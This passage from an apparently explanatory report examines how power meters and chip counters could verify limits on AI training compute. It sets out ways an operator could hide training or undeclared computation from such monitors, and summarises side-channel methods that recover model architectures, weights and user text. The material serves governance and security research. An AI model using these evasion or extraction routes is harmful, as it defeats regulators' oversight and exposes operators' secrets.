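To avoid daily false alarms, Kimpson and colleagues combine the evidence from many windows instead of acting on each one. They compare each window with 5,000 simulated windows of permitted work and find *p*, roughly the share that score at least as high. They then assign the window the value 1/(2√*p*), which is 5 if only 1% of permitted windows score as high and 0.71 for an ordinary window with a *p* of 0.5. The monitor multiplies these values as they arrive and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000.

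If the windows of permitted work are independent, the chance of a false alarm is at most one in a thousand, however long the monitor runs. In 2,000 simulated days of permitted work, the monitor raised three false alarms.

With this test, the monitor caught 44% of the best-hidden runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Watching longer would not have caught many more, because in nearly all the remaining runs the product did not tend to grow. For the form of concealment that hid 55% of windows, the monitor caught every run within six hours.

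### Measurements from real training runs

The simulations assume that a large run completes about one step a second. Published measurements support this only in part. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) shows a power recording from a large training job on H100s. Most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 Hz, a band that includes the detector's whole search range. But Jensen and colleagues, who used a recording based on the same data, point out that its largest dips came about every 22 seconds. Chatterjee and colleagues put the usual rhythm of training at 0.1 to 1 Hz, or one to ten seconds per step, and *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives the same range.

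The detector could therefore miss some large runs because their steps are too slow. Its search range starts at 0.3 Hz, or one step every 3.3 seconds. A slower cycle with abrupt changes in power also causes weaker fluctuations at multiples of its frequency. The tracker might detect these, but Kimpson and colleagues did not test this. They suggest that a verifier could extend the search to lower frequencies by using longer frames. A 48-second frame would contain as many cycles at 0.1 Hz as a 16-second frame does at 0.3 Hz, but the verifier would have to record for longer to get the same number of frames.

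Real training may be easier to detect than simulated training in one respect, the size of its power drops. Jensen and colleagues report drops of about 80% in H100 power, whereas Ko and Zhu assumed 30%.

Measurements of inference would be just as useful, since the false-alarm rate depends on a model of inference that nobody has checked against real readings. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a public set of power recordings, includes inference and fine-tuning. Its recordings come from the GPUs' own sensors and cover one to four H100s, so they can't show what a meter would record at a large site. Kimpson and colleagues plan a study with several GPUs and an external meter, but did not have the equipment for it in October 2026.

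### Other work with the same rhythm

The tracker detects any regular rhythm, whether or not training causes it. To see how serious this problem is, Kimpson and colleagues simulated several loads that do not train a model, including a non-AI program with a similar cycle, inference requests that arrive at regular intervals, and an oscillation in the hardware that controls a chip's power. Three classifiers that used more information than the tracker's single score each flagged at least 97% of the recordings of every load.

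More sophisticated analysis won't solve this, because a power meter can't distinguish two programs that draw power in exactly the same pattern. In April 2026, Ansari noted that no published study gave false-alarm rates for detecting training from power alone. Kimpson and colleagues have now reported a rate, but it applies only to the mix of work they simulated. A site that runs climate models or large batches of inference might produce many more false alarms.

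Some of these rhythms may matter less across a whole site than on one chip. A real A100 showed a power-control oscillation at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz, within the search range, but the controllers of thousands of chips would not normally oscillate in step. The verifier could list the known rhythms from persistent sources at each site, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their instruments. Making the list would require access to the site's hardware, and an operator who knew the list could exploit it.

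The tracker also gives no reliable indication of a run's size, which is a problem if the rules allow fine-tuning or small training runs.

A small training run could also be hard to notice at a site doing mostly inference. The classifiers caught a training run that used half the power behind the meter, but Kimpson and colleagues did not report results for this case. Metering each switchboard separately should make such a run easier to find. At Meta's site, each switchboard serves about 1,400 GPUs on average.

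### Power smoothing

The most serious obstacle is equipment that removes the power swings before they reach the meter. Grid operators want this equipment for reasons unrelated to verification. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) reports changes of up to 194 megawatts a second in a power trace derived from an H100 training job, while a fast gas turbine, according to Jensen and colleagues, can change its output by perhaps 10 to 20 megawatts a minute. Regular swings can also set off oscillations in the grid or strain generator shafts.

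Several grid operators have therefore proposed limits. A proposal in Texas would bar a site's power from repeatedly changing by more than 10 megawatts within five seconds. The American Transmission Company would limit regular swings faster than 0.1 Hz to 25 megawatts.

Ardestani and colleagues describe software that smooths power draw by giving Meta's GPUs extra calculations when the training job leaves them underused. On a large training cluster, it removed the visible pulses from the power readings and reduced performance by less than 3%. Nvidia has built a similar function into its GB200 chips, which can keep their power above a set minimum. When Choukse and colleagues simulated a minimum of 90% of the chip's rated power, energy use rose by 10.5%. Batteries avoid most of this waste by charging during the dips and discharging during the peaks. Jensen and colleagues have built a 10-kilowatt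 prototype that fits into a rack's power supply and spreads a sudden change in power draw over 30 seconds or more.

These figures weaken the claim that hiding training requires a large overhead. An operator who would need 93% more compute to disguise the rhythm might be able to flatten it with an overhead of only a few percent, and would have a legitimate reason to install the equipment.

However, power that is smooth enough for the grid may still contain a detectable rhythm. A limit of 10 megawatts leaves room for substantial swings, and the tracker responds to how clearly a rhythm stands out, not to its size in megawatts. In one set of simulations, Kimpson and colleagues filled in the main job's dips to different degrees, and the tracker still caught every run. That may be because the simulated site also had small training jobs, whose rhythms could have become easier to detect once the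 main job's power was flatter. The researchers did not model a battery large enough to flatten the site's power completely.

If a battery smooths the data centre's power draw, the verifier can place a meter between the battery and the chips, or measure the battery itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the batteries are inside the racks, the meters must go there too, and the verifier loses much of the convenience of measuring a whole building. Moving the meter doesn't help if the GPUs smooth their own power draw.

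### Training that doesn't keep in step

Kimpson and colleagues designed the detector for synchronous training, in which all the GPUs complete each step together. If groups of chips worked at different times, their power swings would partly cancel out. Choukse and colleagues encourage developers to explore less synchronous methods because these would strain the grid less, although they can make a model less accurate or slower to train.

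Reinforcement learning could also be difficult to detect because a run includes long periods of inference while the model generates its own training examples. The simulations did not cover this kind of training.

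## How much hidden computation a power reading can rule out

A limit on the number of operations requires a count, which a verifier can't get from the rhythm of the power supply. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues calculate how much undeclared computation a chip could do before its energy use became too high for the declared work to explain. For an A100, the worst case is 116% of the chip's maximum computation in the declared number format. Disclosures by the operator and assumptions about the hidden work can reduce this to 5.9%, but no verifier could meet all the conditions today.

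### Why one energy total fits many amounts of work

A chip uses some energy as overhead, even when idle, and the rest on operations. If every operation took the same amount, the verifier could subtract the overhead and divide. But the amount varies widely. Whenever a transistor switches, it charges or discharges a tiny electrical load, so the energy of one operation is roughly

*e* = *α* × *C* × *V*²

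Here *C* is the capacitance (the size of the electrical load) of the circuits involved, *α* is the share of that capacitance that switches, and *V* is the supply voltage. Clock speed is not in the formula because a faster clock increases the number of operations per second but not the energy per operation, unless the voltage also rises.

Kimpson and colleagues measured the energy per operation on an A100 by multiplying matrices in 60 different ways, using five number formats and six kinds of values, and either reusing the same data or repeatedly fetching new data from the chip's main memory. The energy ranged from 0.786 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation for 8-bit zeros to 19.5 picojoules for 32-bit numbers chosen to make as many bits as possible switch. If a meter shows that a chip used 100 joules on arithmetic, the chip could have done anywhere from about 5 trillion to 127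 trillion operations.

Number format had the largest effect on energy. Changing it alone altered the energy by a factor of 13.5, because wider numbers need larger circuits. Changing only the values altered it by a factor of 1.88, and changing only where the data came from altered it by a factor of 1.04. The last factor is small because large matrix multiplications use each number many times once the chip has fetched it. The researchers expect a larger effect in work that depends more on memory. They couldn't control the clock, and therefore the voltage, on the cluster they used, but they estimate from device physics that voltage could change the energy by a factor of about 1.5.

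Other researchers have also found that power draw depends on the values being multiplied. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, multiplied matrices of the same size on an A100. The chip drew 239 watts when each matrix's entries were identical and 398 watts when they were random. Arithmetic circuits use most of their energy when their inputs change, so many transistors don't switch when the same number is repeated. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reviews later experiments in which the values changed GPU power by almost 40%. The experimenters repeated some of those tests on an H100 and a V100, an older data-centre GPU.

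### From unexplained energy to a bound

Suppose the operator declares *D* operations and also performs *U* undeclared ones. If a declared operation takes energy *d*, an undeclared one takes *u*, and the overhead is *O*, the total is

*E* = *dD* + *uU* + *O*

The verifier knows *E* from the meter and *D* from the declaration, but only a range for *d* and *O*. Hidden work can only add energy, so only a high total is suspicious. An honest operator's total could be as high as *d*ₘₐₓ*D* + *O*ₘₐₓ, and the verifier has to accept any reading up to that level. Hidden work can therefore use whatever energy lies between the actual cost of the declared work and the highest cost that the verifier would believe. This allows the most hidden operations when *d*, *u* and *O* are all at their lowest:

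*U* ≤ [(*d*ₘₐₓ − *d*ₘᵢₙ) × *D* + (*O*ₘₐₓ − *O*ₘᵢₙ)] / *u*ₘᵢₙ

Hidden work also takes time. If the declared work needs a share *h* of the chip's capacity, at most 1 − *h* is left for hidden work. The chip may get through more operations in that time if the hidden work uses a lower-precision format than the declared work. An A100, for example, can do 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit integers and 312 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

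The bound *β* is the smaller of the energy limit and the time limit. Kimpson and colleagues express it as a fraction of the operations that the chip could perform in the declared format during the whole period:

*β*(*h*) = min[*sh* + *b*, *γ*(1 − *h*)]

The slope *s* is (*d*ₘₐₓ − *d*ₘᵢₙ)/*u*ₘᵢₙ, and the intercept *b* is the uncertainty about overhead power divided by the product of *u*ₘᵢₙ and the chip's peak speed. The capacity ratio *γ* is the peak speed of the hidden format divided by that of the declared one. As declared use rises, uncertainty about energy grows and spare time shrinks, so *β* is highest where the two limits meet.

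The derivation assumes that the declared work ran. An operator could declare work it never did and spend that work's energy on hidden computation without changing the total energy use. The verifier therefore needs separate evidence that the declared work ran, such as re-execution or a cryptographic proof, for the bound to hold.

### The figures for an A100

Kimpson and colleagues found that computation with 16-bit numbers took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation, depending mostly on the numbers' values. For a chip declared to be using 16-bit numbers, that range applies only if the verifier can also confirm the format.

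To measure the energy used by undeclared operations, the researchers recorded ten-second periods with a fixed amount of declared work and added different amounts of 8-bit multiplication. Each extra operation took about 0.53 picojoules, and they used the lower confidence limit of 0.51. To estimate the overhead, they took 25 readings of the chip's power while it was idle. The lowest was 62.9 watts, before any program had started, and the highest was 96.2 watts, just after a heavy job. Allowing 5% for meter error at each end gave an uncertainty of 41.2 watts.

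The slope and intercept are then

*s* = (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 = 2.14

*b* = 41.2 / (0.51 × 10^(−12) × 312 × 10^12) = 0.26

With a capacity ratio of 2, the limits meet where 2.14*h* + 0.26 = 2(1 − *h*). This gives *h* = 0.42 and *β* = 1.16.

| Declared use of the chip | Limit from energy | Limit from time | *β* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
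| 60% | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

At 42% use, the chip does 131 trillion declared operations a second. The verifier's uncertainty about the power these operations draw is 143 watts, and the overhead adds 41 watts. At 0.51 picojoules per operation, the combined 184 watts could power about 361 trillion hidden operations a second, which is 1.16 times the chip's peak 16-bit rate.

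A value above 1 means that the verifier can't rule out more hidden operations than the chip could have done in 16-bit arithmetic if it had done nothing else for the whole period. The chip could do that many within its physical limits only because the hidden operations may use 8-bit arithmetic, which runs twice as fast.

If the verifier can assume any hidden work also uses 16-bit numbers, *β* falls to 0.66, because 16-bit operations are slower and take at least 0.76 picojoules. Kimpson and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for frontier training, since they don't think training from scratch in 8-bit integers is viable. The assumption is less reliable for newer chips. A study published by the European Union's Joint Research Centre reports promising results from training with 8-bit floating-point numbers, which chips typically process twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

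All these energy figures come from the GPU's own counter, although the method is meant for a meter outside the chip. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023), which tested more than 70 GPUs, found that the power readings of the A100 and H100 cover only 25% of the running time. Nvidia doesn't document whether the energy counter has the same gaps. Such gaps should matter little in experiments that repeat one calculation for over a second, but they could matter more for the less regular work a verifier would measure. An external meter would also measure cooling and losses in the power supply, which would increase the uncertainty about overhead.

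### How much of the bound is real

The bound of 1.16 combines the lowest energy use for declared work, the lowest overhead and the lowest energy use for hidden work, and perhaps no actual program can achieve all three at once. To measure how much hidden work is possible in practice, Kimpson and colleagues compared pairs of ten-second runs that did the same declared work and used nearly the same energy. One run in each pair did only the declared work, while the other also performed hidden 8-bit operations.

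The largest amount of hidden computation that passed the energy test was 41% of the chip's capacity, at 21.6% declared use. The formula gives 72% for that level of use, so the true limit there is between the two. The run with hidden work that used the most energy came within 1% of failing the test.

The worst case over all levels of use therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16. The upper figure is based on Nvidia's published peak speeds, which the researchers' programs didn't reach. With the speeds they measured, it would be 0.91. A skilled operator might write faster programs, so a cautious verifier would use 1.16. Even 0.41 is a lot of uncertainty for a rule that depends on counting operations. The experiment showed that the extra operations fit within the energy and time available, but it didn't show that they could train a useful model.

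### What further disclosure buys

A verifier can narrow the bound by learning more about the declared work or the overhead, or by assuming more about the hidden work. Kimpson and colleagues add these conditions one at a time.

The researchers begin with the clock speed and the location of the data. A chip's voltage depends on its clock speed, so a verifier who knows the speed can work out the voltage. The operator could let the chip send signed clock readings, agree to fixed speeds, or allow an antenna beside the rack to pick up the clock from the chip's magnetic emissions. Disclosing the clock speed would reveal little about the content of the work. However, none of these methods is ready for use, and the researchers give no value of *β* for this step because they couldn't vary the clock.

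Next, the verifier repeats the declared work on its own hardware and measures the energy. This removes most of the uncertainty about the declared operations and reduces *β* to 0.34. The operator has to supply the program and the numbers it processed, which for an AI model include the weights and data. The operator might do this inside a trusted cluster like the one Shavit proposed, but the check would no longer be content-agnostic.

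The *β* of 0.34 assumes that the verifier's hardware and the operator's differ by 0.05 picojoules per operation. Three more A100s were within 2–3% of the first, which would give a *β* of 0.29 to 0.32. A different type of chip might differ by 0.2 picojoules, which would raise *β* to 0.54. If the verifier doesn't know the operator's clock speed, *β* stays at about 1, and the verifier would learn almost nothing about hidden work even if the operator handed over its most sensitive files.

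The step from 0.34 to 0.071 requires no disclosure, only an assumption about how much energy hidden work takes per operation. The figure of 0.51 picojoules comes from multiplying zeros, which accomplishes nothing. As an example of useful work, Kimpson and colleagues ran one layer of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, on real text, mostly in 8-bit arithmetic. The more efficient of their two set-ups used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation. If hidden work always takes that much, the same unexplained energy allows only about a fifth as many operations.

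This is the least secure step. The researchers stress that 2.53 picojoules isn't a minimum for all useful work, and their other measurements suggest that the real minimum could be lower. Training consists mainly of large matrix multiplications, and multiplying large matrices of random 16-bit numbers took at most 2.19 picojoules per operation, even including the chip's idle power.

Finally, the verifier can assume that a chip that is running throughout the period never has overhead as low as a cold chip's. This assumption cuts the uncertainty from 41.2 to 31.3 watts and lowers *β* to 0.059.

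The table shows the total number of operations that a verifier couldn't rule out at a site with 10,000 A100s. Each row also includes the conditions in the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | What the operator discloses | *β* | Operations not excluded in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount and format of declared work | Both, with evidence that the work ran | 1.16 | 9.4 × 10^24 |
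| Clock speed and location of data | Clock readings or fixed speeds, and how the program uses memory | Not measured | Not measured |
| Energy of declared work, from re-running it | Program, weights and data | 0.34 | 2.7 × 10^24 |
| Hidden work takes at least 2.53 picojoules per operation | Nothing | 0.071 | 5.7 × 10^23 |
| Chips are never cold | Nothing | 0.059 | 4.8 × 10^23 |

The operations that the power reading cannot rule out would total 10^26 in about eleven months at the rate in the top row, and in about 17 years at the rate in the bottom row. Both estimates use the result for one chip multiplied by 10,000. Kimpson and colleagues do not give a bound for a whole site, because the operator decides how to divide the declared work among the chips, and shared cooling and power equipment adds uncertainty.

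Measuring the overhead seems better than assuming more about the hidden work. If a trusted instrument on site measured the overhead directly, the uncertainty would fall to about 8.5 watts, all of it from meter error. Kimpson and colleagues calculate that this would lower the final *β* to 0.030. Without any assumption about the hidden work, the same formula gives 0.14, down from 0.34. The operator would have to disclose only how much power its chips use when they aren't computing, which is far less sensitive than its weights.

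### What a legal count includes

European Commission guidelines on the AI Act (2025) require companies to estimate their training compute to within 30%, which suggests how precise a count should be. When *β* is 0.34, the declared work fills 83% of the chip's capacity, so the hidden work could be 41% as large as the declared work. Re-running the declared work would therefore not be enough to achieve that precision. The comparison isn't exact, because the 30% margin is for a company's honest estimate, while *β* allows for deliberate concealment.

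The guidelines also count some operations and exclude others, regardless of how much energy they take. An 8-bit operation counts as much as a 32-bit one. Companies must include inference used to generate private training data, including examples they discard, but may leave out safety evaluations and calculations that a chip repeats to save memory. All of this work uses electricity, so even a perfect count of a chip's operations would not give the legal total unless the operator also disclosed what each job was for.

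The Joint Research Centre study compares two ways for a company to make its own count. One starts from the numbers of active weights and training tokens, which companies may regard as secrets. The other multiplies the number of chips, their peak speed, the training time and the average utilisation, meaning the share of the peak speed that the chips actually achieve. Epoch AI used this second method to estimate the training compute of iGPT-L, a model from 2020:

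2,500 chip-days × 86,400 seconds × 125 × 10^12 operations a second × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21

The developer had disclosed the chip-days, but Epoch AI had to assume a utilisation of 30%. The Joint Research Centre puts utilisation for language models usually between 20% and 60%, so the computation estimated from the same chip-days can vary threefold. The study considers utilisation less sensitive information than model design or data. Among 23 models with enough public information to use both methods, the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. An honest operator can therefore give a fairly good count of its computation by disclosing its chips, hours and utilisation, without revealing much about its model.

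### Estimating training from power and utilisation

*FLOP Around and Find Out* describes an attempt to estimate the operations in a training run from sensor readings. The author first tried this on a Jetson Orin Nano, a single-board computer that has a small Nvidia GPU and uses at most 25 watts. The estimator combined the board's power readings with a utilisation reading that showed how often the memory was active:

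operations = (energy above idle − energy for moving data − other overhead) / energy per operation

The author fitted the constants to 14 small training runs with known operation counts and tested the formula on seven others. Across 200 random divisions of the runs, the average error was 4.5%, but in 59% of the divisions at least one run was off by more than 10%.

The next experiment used a pair of V100s and 88 training set-ups. With power as the only input, the median error was 12.9%. Adding readings of memory activity and of traffic between the two GPUs raised the error to 15.1%, but a small neural network that used all three inputs reduced it to 10.4%.

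These errors are much smaller than a *β* of 1.16 would suggest because the estimator relies on conditions that an uncooperative operator need not respect. It takes the energy per operation from ordinary training runs and assumes that other runs are similar. All the test runs on the Jetson used 32-bit numbers and all those on the V100s used 16-bit numbers, so numerical precision, which affects energy most, never changed within an experiment. Every run also trained the same general kind of model on random tokens and kept the GPUs busy at least 80% of the time. The estimator might help a regulator check a cooperative company's figures, but *β* describes what the regulator still can't rule out if the company is dishonest.

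Training runs designed to mislead the estimator on the V100s raised its median error to about 25% under the strongest strategy, and the worst estimate was 41% too low. The neural network had been the most accurate version of the estimator, but it was the easiest to mislead. The true worst case could be larger, because one person designed both the estimator and the tests against it, and excluded any strategy that more than doubled the GPU time. With an error of 41%, a run of 10^26 operations would be estimated at 5.9 × 10^25, so a regulator would have to start asking questions at estimates well below the legal threshold.

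## What physical measurements still reveal about a model

Readings that help a verifier estimate how much work a chip did can also contain information about the model. Rahman and Tajdari say their signals involve no access to weights, training data or hyperparameters. But Kimpson and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which observers used physical side channels to recover models' hyperparameters and architectures (how many layers a network has, what each one does and how large it is).

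Most of these experiments come from computer security researchers who wanted to warn companies about model theft. Researchers have recovered model architectures several times, once with a $3 sensor. Recovering weights has proved far harder, and none of these experiments recovered training data.

### Architectures

In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) placed a magnetic sensor a few millimetres from a GPU's power cable and took 47,000 readings a second while the GPU ran a neural network. They tried to reconstruct 64 networks, each from a single recording, and recovered the exact sequence of operations for 40 of them. On average, their reconstructions needed corrections to about 12% of the sequence. They also estimated the settings of convolutional layers, the main component of many image classifiers, with 96–97% accuracy.

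The researchers then trained new networks from recovered plans. For ResNet-101, an image classifier with about a hundred layers, the copies scored between 91.4% and 91.9% on a standard test, and the original scored 91.6%. A competitor with the plan would still need the data and chips to train the model, but could skip much of the design work.

Maia and colleagues knew the size of the network's inputs and had a GPU of the same type to learn from. When they left the target's GPU type out of their examples, they correctly identified 61% to 94% of the signal, depending on the type. A treaty verifier would probably know which chips it was monitoring. The experiment covered only inference on single GPUs, and mostly image classifiers, so it is weak evidence about a language model spread over thousands of chips. But a verifier would watch a training run for weeks, and Maia and colleagues expect many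 recordings of the same network could improve the reconstruction.

Maia and colleagues put their sensor in the same place as the current probe in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. That probe could still detect training at 38,000 readings a second, not far below the rate they used. Slowing the probe to that rate might therefore not hide the architecture.

Much slower readings can also identify a model if the observer has a list of candidates. *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) used only a data-centre GPU's own power and temperature readings, taken seven times a second for two minutes. The researchers studied transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer is a stack of similar layers, each with several "attention heads" that relate the tokens to one another. Among nine models the researchers had built, they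 identified the number of heads every time and the number of layers at least 96% of the time. Among eight published language models, they identified the right family 89% of the time on average.

Chaudhuri and colleagues had recordings of every model on the list, so they did not show that slow readings can reveal an unfamiliar design. Their result is still a problem for a monitor based on the chip's counters. When they told Nvidia about it, the company replied that customers with sensitive work should turn this telemetry off, but a verifier would ask them to keep it on.

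An observer may be able to identify a model's architecture without touching the server. Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, picked up radio emissions from five types of consumer GPU and tested their method on 260 previously unseen networks. They identified layers with 97.6% accuracy and layer settings with 94.0%. On one GPU tested at different distances, accuracy for layers was about 87% at five metres but fell to 42% at seven. Concrete, wood and glass walls made little difference.

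These tests also ran inference on only one GPU at a time. In a data centre, the emissions of thousands of similar chips would overlap, and Xiao and colleagues leave systems with several GPUs to future work. Their result matters most for the terms of access, because an operator that agreed to a slow power meter would also have to worry that the people who install and service it could bring in an emissions sensor in a bag.

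### Weights

The current in a power cable depends somewhat on the numbers a chip multiplies, but it reflects the combined effects of thousands of calculations at once. Maia and colleagues found that the signal they measured varied with the kind of operation, not the values. Researchers have had to measure much closer to the chip to recover individual weights.

*BarraCUDA* (2023) reports recovering weights from two small Nvidia boards. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) improved on that work and extended it to tensor cores, the circuits that GPUs use for most AI calculations. The researchers recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. A model with a trillion weights has about 3.5 billion times as many. The recovery required a probe directly above the exposed chip, control over the network's inputs and typically 100,000 or more recordings.

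Horvath and colleagues also tested a language model with a billion weights, using an antenna a metre away from the GPU and behind glass. They targeted three weights and assumed they already knew the seven before each one. After two million recordings, the correct value ranked first among 5,106 candidates for one weight, fifth for another and twelfth for the third. They describe this as evidence that information about weights leaks at a distance, but say exploiting it is "not yet practical".

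Training should make such an attack even harder, because the method compares many recordings of the same weights and training changes the weights at every step. The risk is greater during inference, when the weights stay fixed.

A company that fine-tunes a public model with LoRA has far fewer weights to keep secret, because anyone can download the rest. Horvath and colleagues therefore see LoRA weights as the more realistic target.

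The signature check could also help someone recover the model's weights. If inspectors record the declared work with harmless data, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, they know the inputs, which is one of the things an attacker needs. A coil on the power cable is probably too crude to recover weights, but the operator would have good reason to keep any other instrument away from the chips during the recording.

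### Users' text

In a mixture-of-experts model, the text determines which parts of the network, called experts, process each token, so someone who can see which experts are active may be able to work out what the user wrote.

In *MoEcho*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this with invented health records. When the records followed a fixed template, they identified the patient's illness from 116 possibilities 99.8% of the time. They also reconstructed up to 92.8% of the tokens in a model's answers. With free-form prompts, they identified the illness only 57% to 69% of the time, depending on prompt length, even when they read the expert activity directly from the model. They learned much less from a model with only four experts per layer.

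However, Ding and colleagues used a spy program rather than a physical sensor. The program ran on the same machine as the model and shared its hardware and some of its software. Such a program is a danger in a shared cloud, but their result is little evidence of what a meter on a cable could reveal.

In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) studied only the second half of such an attack, which turns a list of active experts into text. Given the complete list for all 24 layers of an OpenAI model with 20 billion weights, they recovered 91.2% of the tokens in passages of 32 tokens. Errors in the list made the reconstruction less accurate but did not prevent it.

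Nobody has yet shown that a power or magnetic sensor can supply that list. Nuriyev and Kulp consider it plausible, especially when a company puts different experts on different GPUs, because an observer would then only need to see which GPU was busy. A separate probe on every chip would record this, but a meter for the whole building would combine the signals from all the GPUs.

### What coarse readings suggest

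A verifier can learn a lot about a training run without any of these attacks. For example, one of Rahman and Tajdari's nine counters measures memory in use. Training with the Adam optimiser typically takes at least 12 bytes of memory per weight: two for the weight, two for its gradient and eight for Adam's running averages. If eight GPUs share one copy of a model and the counter shows 60 gigabytes in use on each, the model has at most about 40 billion weights. The real number could be much lower, because the GPUs also store intermediate results and some programs reserve memory they don't use.

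The rhythm of the power supply gives the time per training step, which helps estimate the batch size. Suppose 10,000 A100s complete a step every two seconds at 40% of their peak speed. Each step then takes

10,000 × 312 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 2 = 2.5 × 10^18 operations.

Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so if the model has 100 billion weights, the batch contains about 4.2 million tokens. If the verifier knows only that utilisation is between 20% and 60%, the estimate ranges from 2.1 to 6.2 million. The pattern within each step may also suggest how the operator has divided the work, such as whether the chips process several smaller batches before each optimiser update.

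Over 90 days, the same run would complete 3.9 million steps and process about 16 trillion tokens, using roughly 10^25 operations in total. Total energy also indicates the run's scale, as long as the operator isn't trying to mislead anyone. The readings would show when the run started, how often it stopped and when it ended, which a competitor might use to guess the date of the next release.

These are estimates, and some depend on one another. But batch size is clearly a hyperparameter, and security researchers usually count the number and size of layers as hyperparameters too. The promise is therefore weakest for hyperparameters, although no experiment here recovered certain ones, such as the learning rate.

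The monitoring is meant to disclose some of this information. A regulator that enforces a threshold of 10^26 operations has to learn roughly how large a training run is. But the same readings may also reveal the batch size to a rival.

### How much a sensor can carry

The amount of data a sensor produces limits how much anyone can learn from it. A one-megabyte recording can't contain more than one megabyte of information, and usually contains much less because of noise and repetition. The figures below are illustrative calculations, not published results. They assume two bytes per reading and a model with a trillion weights stored as 16-bit numbers, or 2 terabytes in total.

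| Sensor | Readings per second | Data per day | Time to collect 2 terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One meter for the whole site | 2 | 0.35 megabytes | 16,000 years |
| Nine counters on one chip | 9 | 1.6 megabytes | 3,500 years |
| Current probe on one chip, slowed down | 38,000 | 6.6 gigabytes | 10 months |
| Current probe on one chip, full speed | 10 million | 1.7 terabytes | 28 hours |

A thief might accept a copy compressed to four bits per weight, which would take a quarter of the time. Even so, the site meter could not leak a large model's weights within any useful period. This protection doesn't depend on trusting the verifier or on the current state of research.

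Data volume is a much weaker limit when every chip has a sensor. Counters on 10,000 chips produce 16 gigabytes a day, so in principle they could produce 2 terabytes in about four months. Slowed-down probes on the same chips could produce as much in 44 minutes. Nothing suggests that anyone could extract weights from those readings, but the obstacle would be the difficulty of the attack rather than a shortage of data.

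The limit also keeps a site meter from revealing large amounts of text. The model that Nuriyev and Kulp studied has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, so specifying one takes about 18 bits. A site meter produces 32 bits a second, enough for fewer than two tokens. Compressing the text could increase that number several times, but a large site can generate many thousands of tokens a second.

Limits on the data rate don't protect small secrets. Ten two-byte numbers could describe the main dimensions of a transformer, and even the site meter produces 20 bytes in five seconds. The data rate doesn't show whether the readings actually contain those numbers. A small set of LoRA weights for a model with 7 billion weights might take up 8 megabytes, as much as the site meter produces in 24 days or the full-speed probe in less than half a second.

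### Slower sensors, fewer signals and masks

The simplest remedy is to record less. A detector for the whole site needs only about two readings a second, so the operator could insist on a meter that can't take them any faster. An electrical filter in front of the meter would remove fast fluctuations before anyone could record them, and the operator could check it more easily than software. The monitor could also discard absolute levels of power and memory use, which Rahman and Tajdari's classifier needs only to separate AI from other work.

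But a slow meter still reveals how long each training step takes, because the verifier detects training by the regular repetition of those steps. If the step time were filtered out, the verifier could no longer detect training.

Restricting one signal may also leave others that are just as useful to an attacker. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), a survey of attacks on self-driving cars, describes how researchers recovered the structure of neural networks from about a thousand power readings a second. Chipmakers later restricted access to those readings. The survey calls such restrictions "necessary but incomplete" because frequency and other readings often remain available. It warns that an attacker could use the remaining readings to narrow down the possible architectures, then use a probe to try to recover the weights.

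Operators could try to hide their models from these measurements. Horvath and colleagues say that metal shielding would stop the leak they measured at a distance, and shielding should not interfere with a power meter. But it wouldn't hide the model from a sensor that the operator has agreed to put on the cable. To do that, the operator would have to change what the chip computes. Maia and colleagues could no longer reconstruct networks reliably when the GPU also ran large amounts of unrelated work, or when they added operations whose results the network never used. Nuriyev and Kulp suggest similar measures to hide which experts are active, such as adding dummy calculations or making the choice of expert partly random.

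All of these measures make the chips slower or less efficient. They also conflict with verification, because unrelated work and pointless calculations can disguise training too. An honest company that masked its architecture could therefore look like one that was hiding training. Under a signature check, it would have to declare the masking, let inspectors record it, and keep it regular enough to match the recording.

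### Releasing only a verdict

The verifier could instead let the sensor take detailed readings but keep them inside a sealed device. The device would run the classifier, delete the readings and send the verifier only the result, "permitted" or "suspicious".

This greatly reduces the flow of information. One verdict a day would produce 90 bits, or about 11 bytes, over a 90-day run. A verdict every five seconds would produce 2,160 bytes a day, enough for a dishonest device to leak a transformer's dimensions in about 13 minutes. The device would have to encode the dimensions as false alarms, which the operator would probably notice, but fewer verdicts are still safer.

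Nuclear arms control offers a precedent. A radiation detector can confirm that a sealed container holds weapons-grade plutonium, but the full measurement could also reveal how the warhead works. In the Trilateral Initiative (1996–2002), the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed equipment with an "information barrier". A computer inside a shielded enclosure compared the measurement with agreed limits, and the inspectors saw only a green or red light.

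But both sides have to trust the enclosure. The country that owns the warhead fears the device might store or transmit the full measurement. The inspectors fear someone has rigged it to show a green light. If either side builds the device alone, the other has reason to refuse it.

One solution is for both sides to agree on a simple design for the measuring device and build several identical copies. The inspectors choose one at random for the measurement and take another apart to look for hidden changes. They can also check that the chosen device gives the right answer for a test object whose contents both sides know. They can't take it home after the measurement, because its memory might contain secrets.

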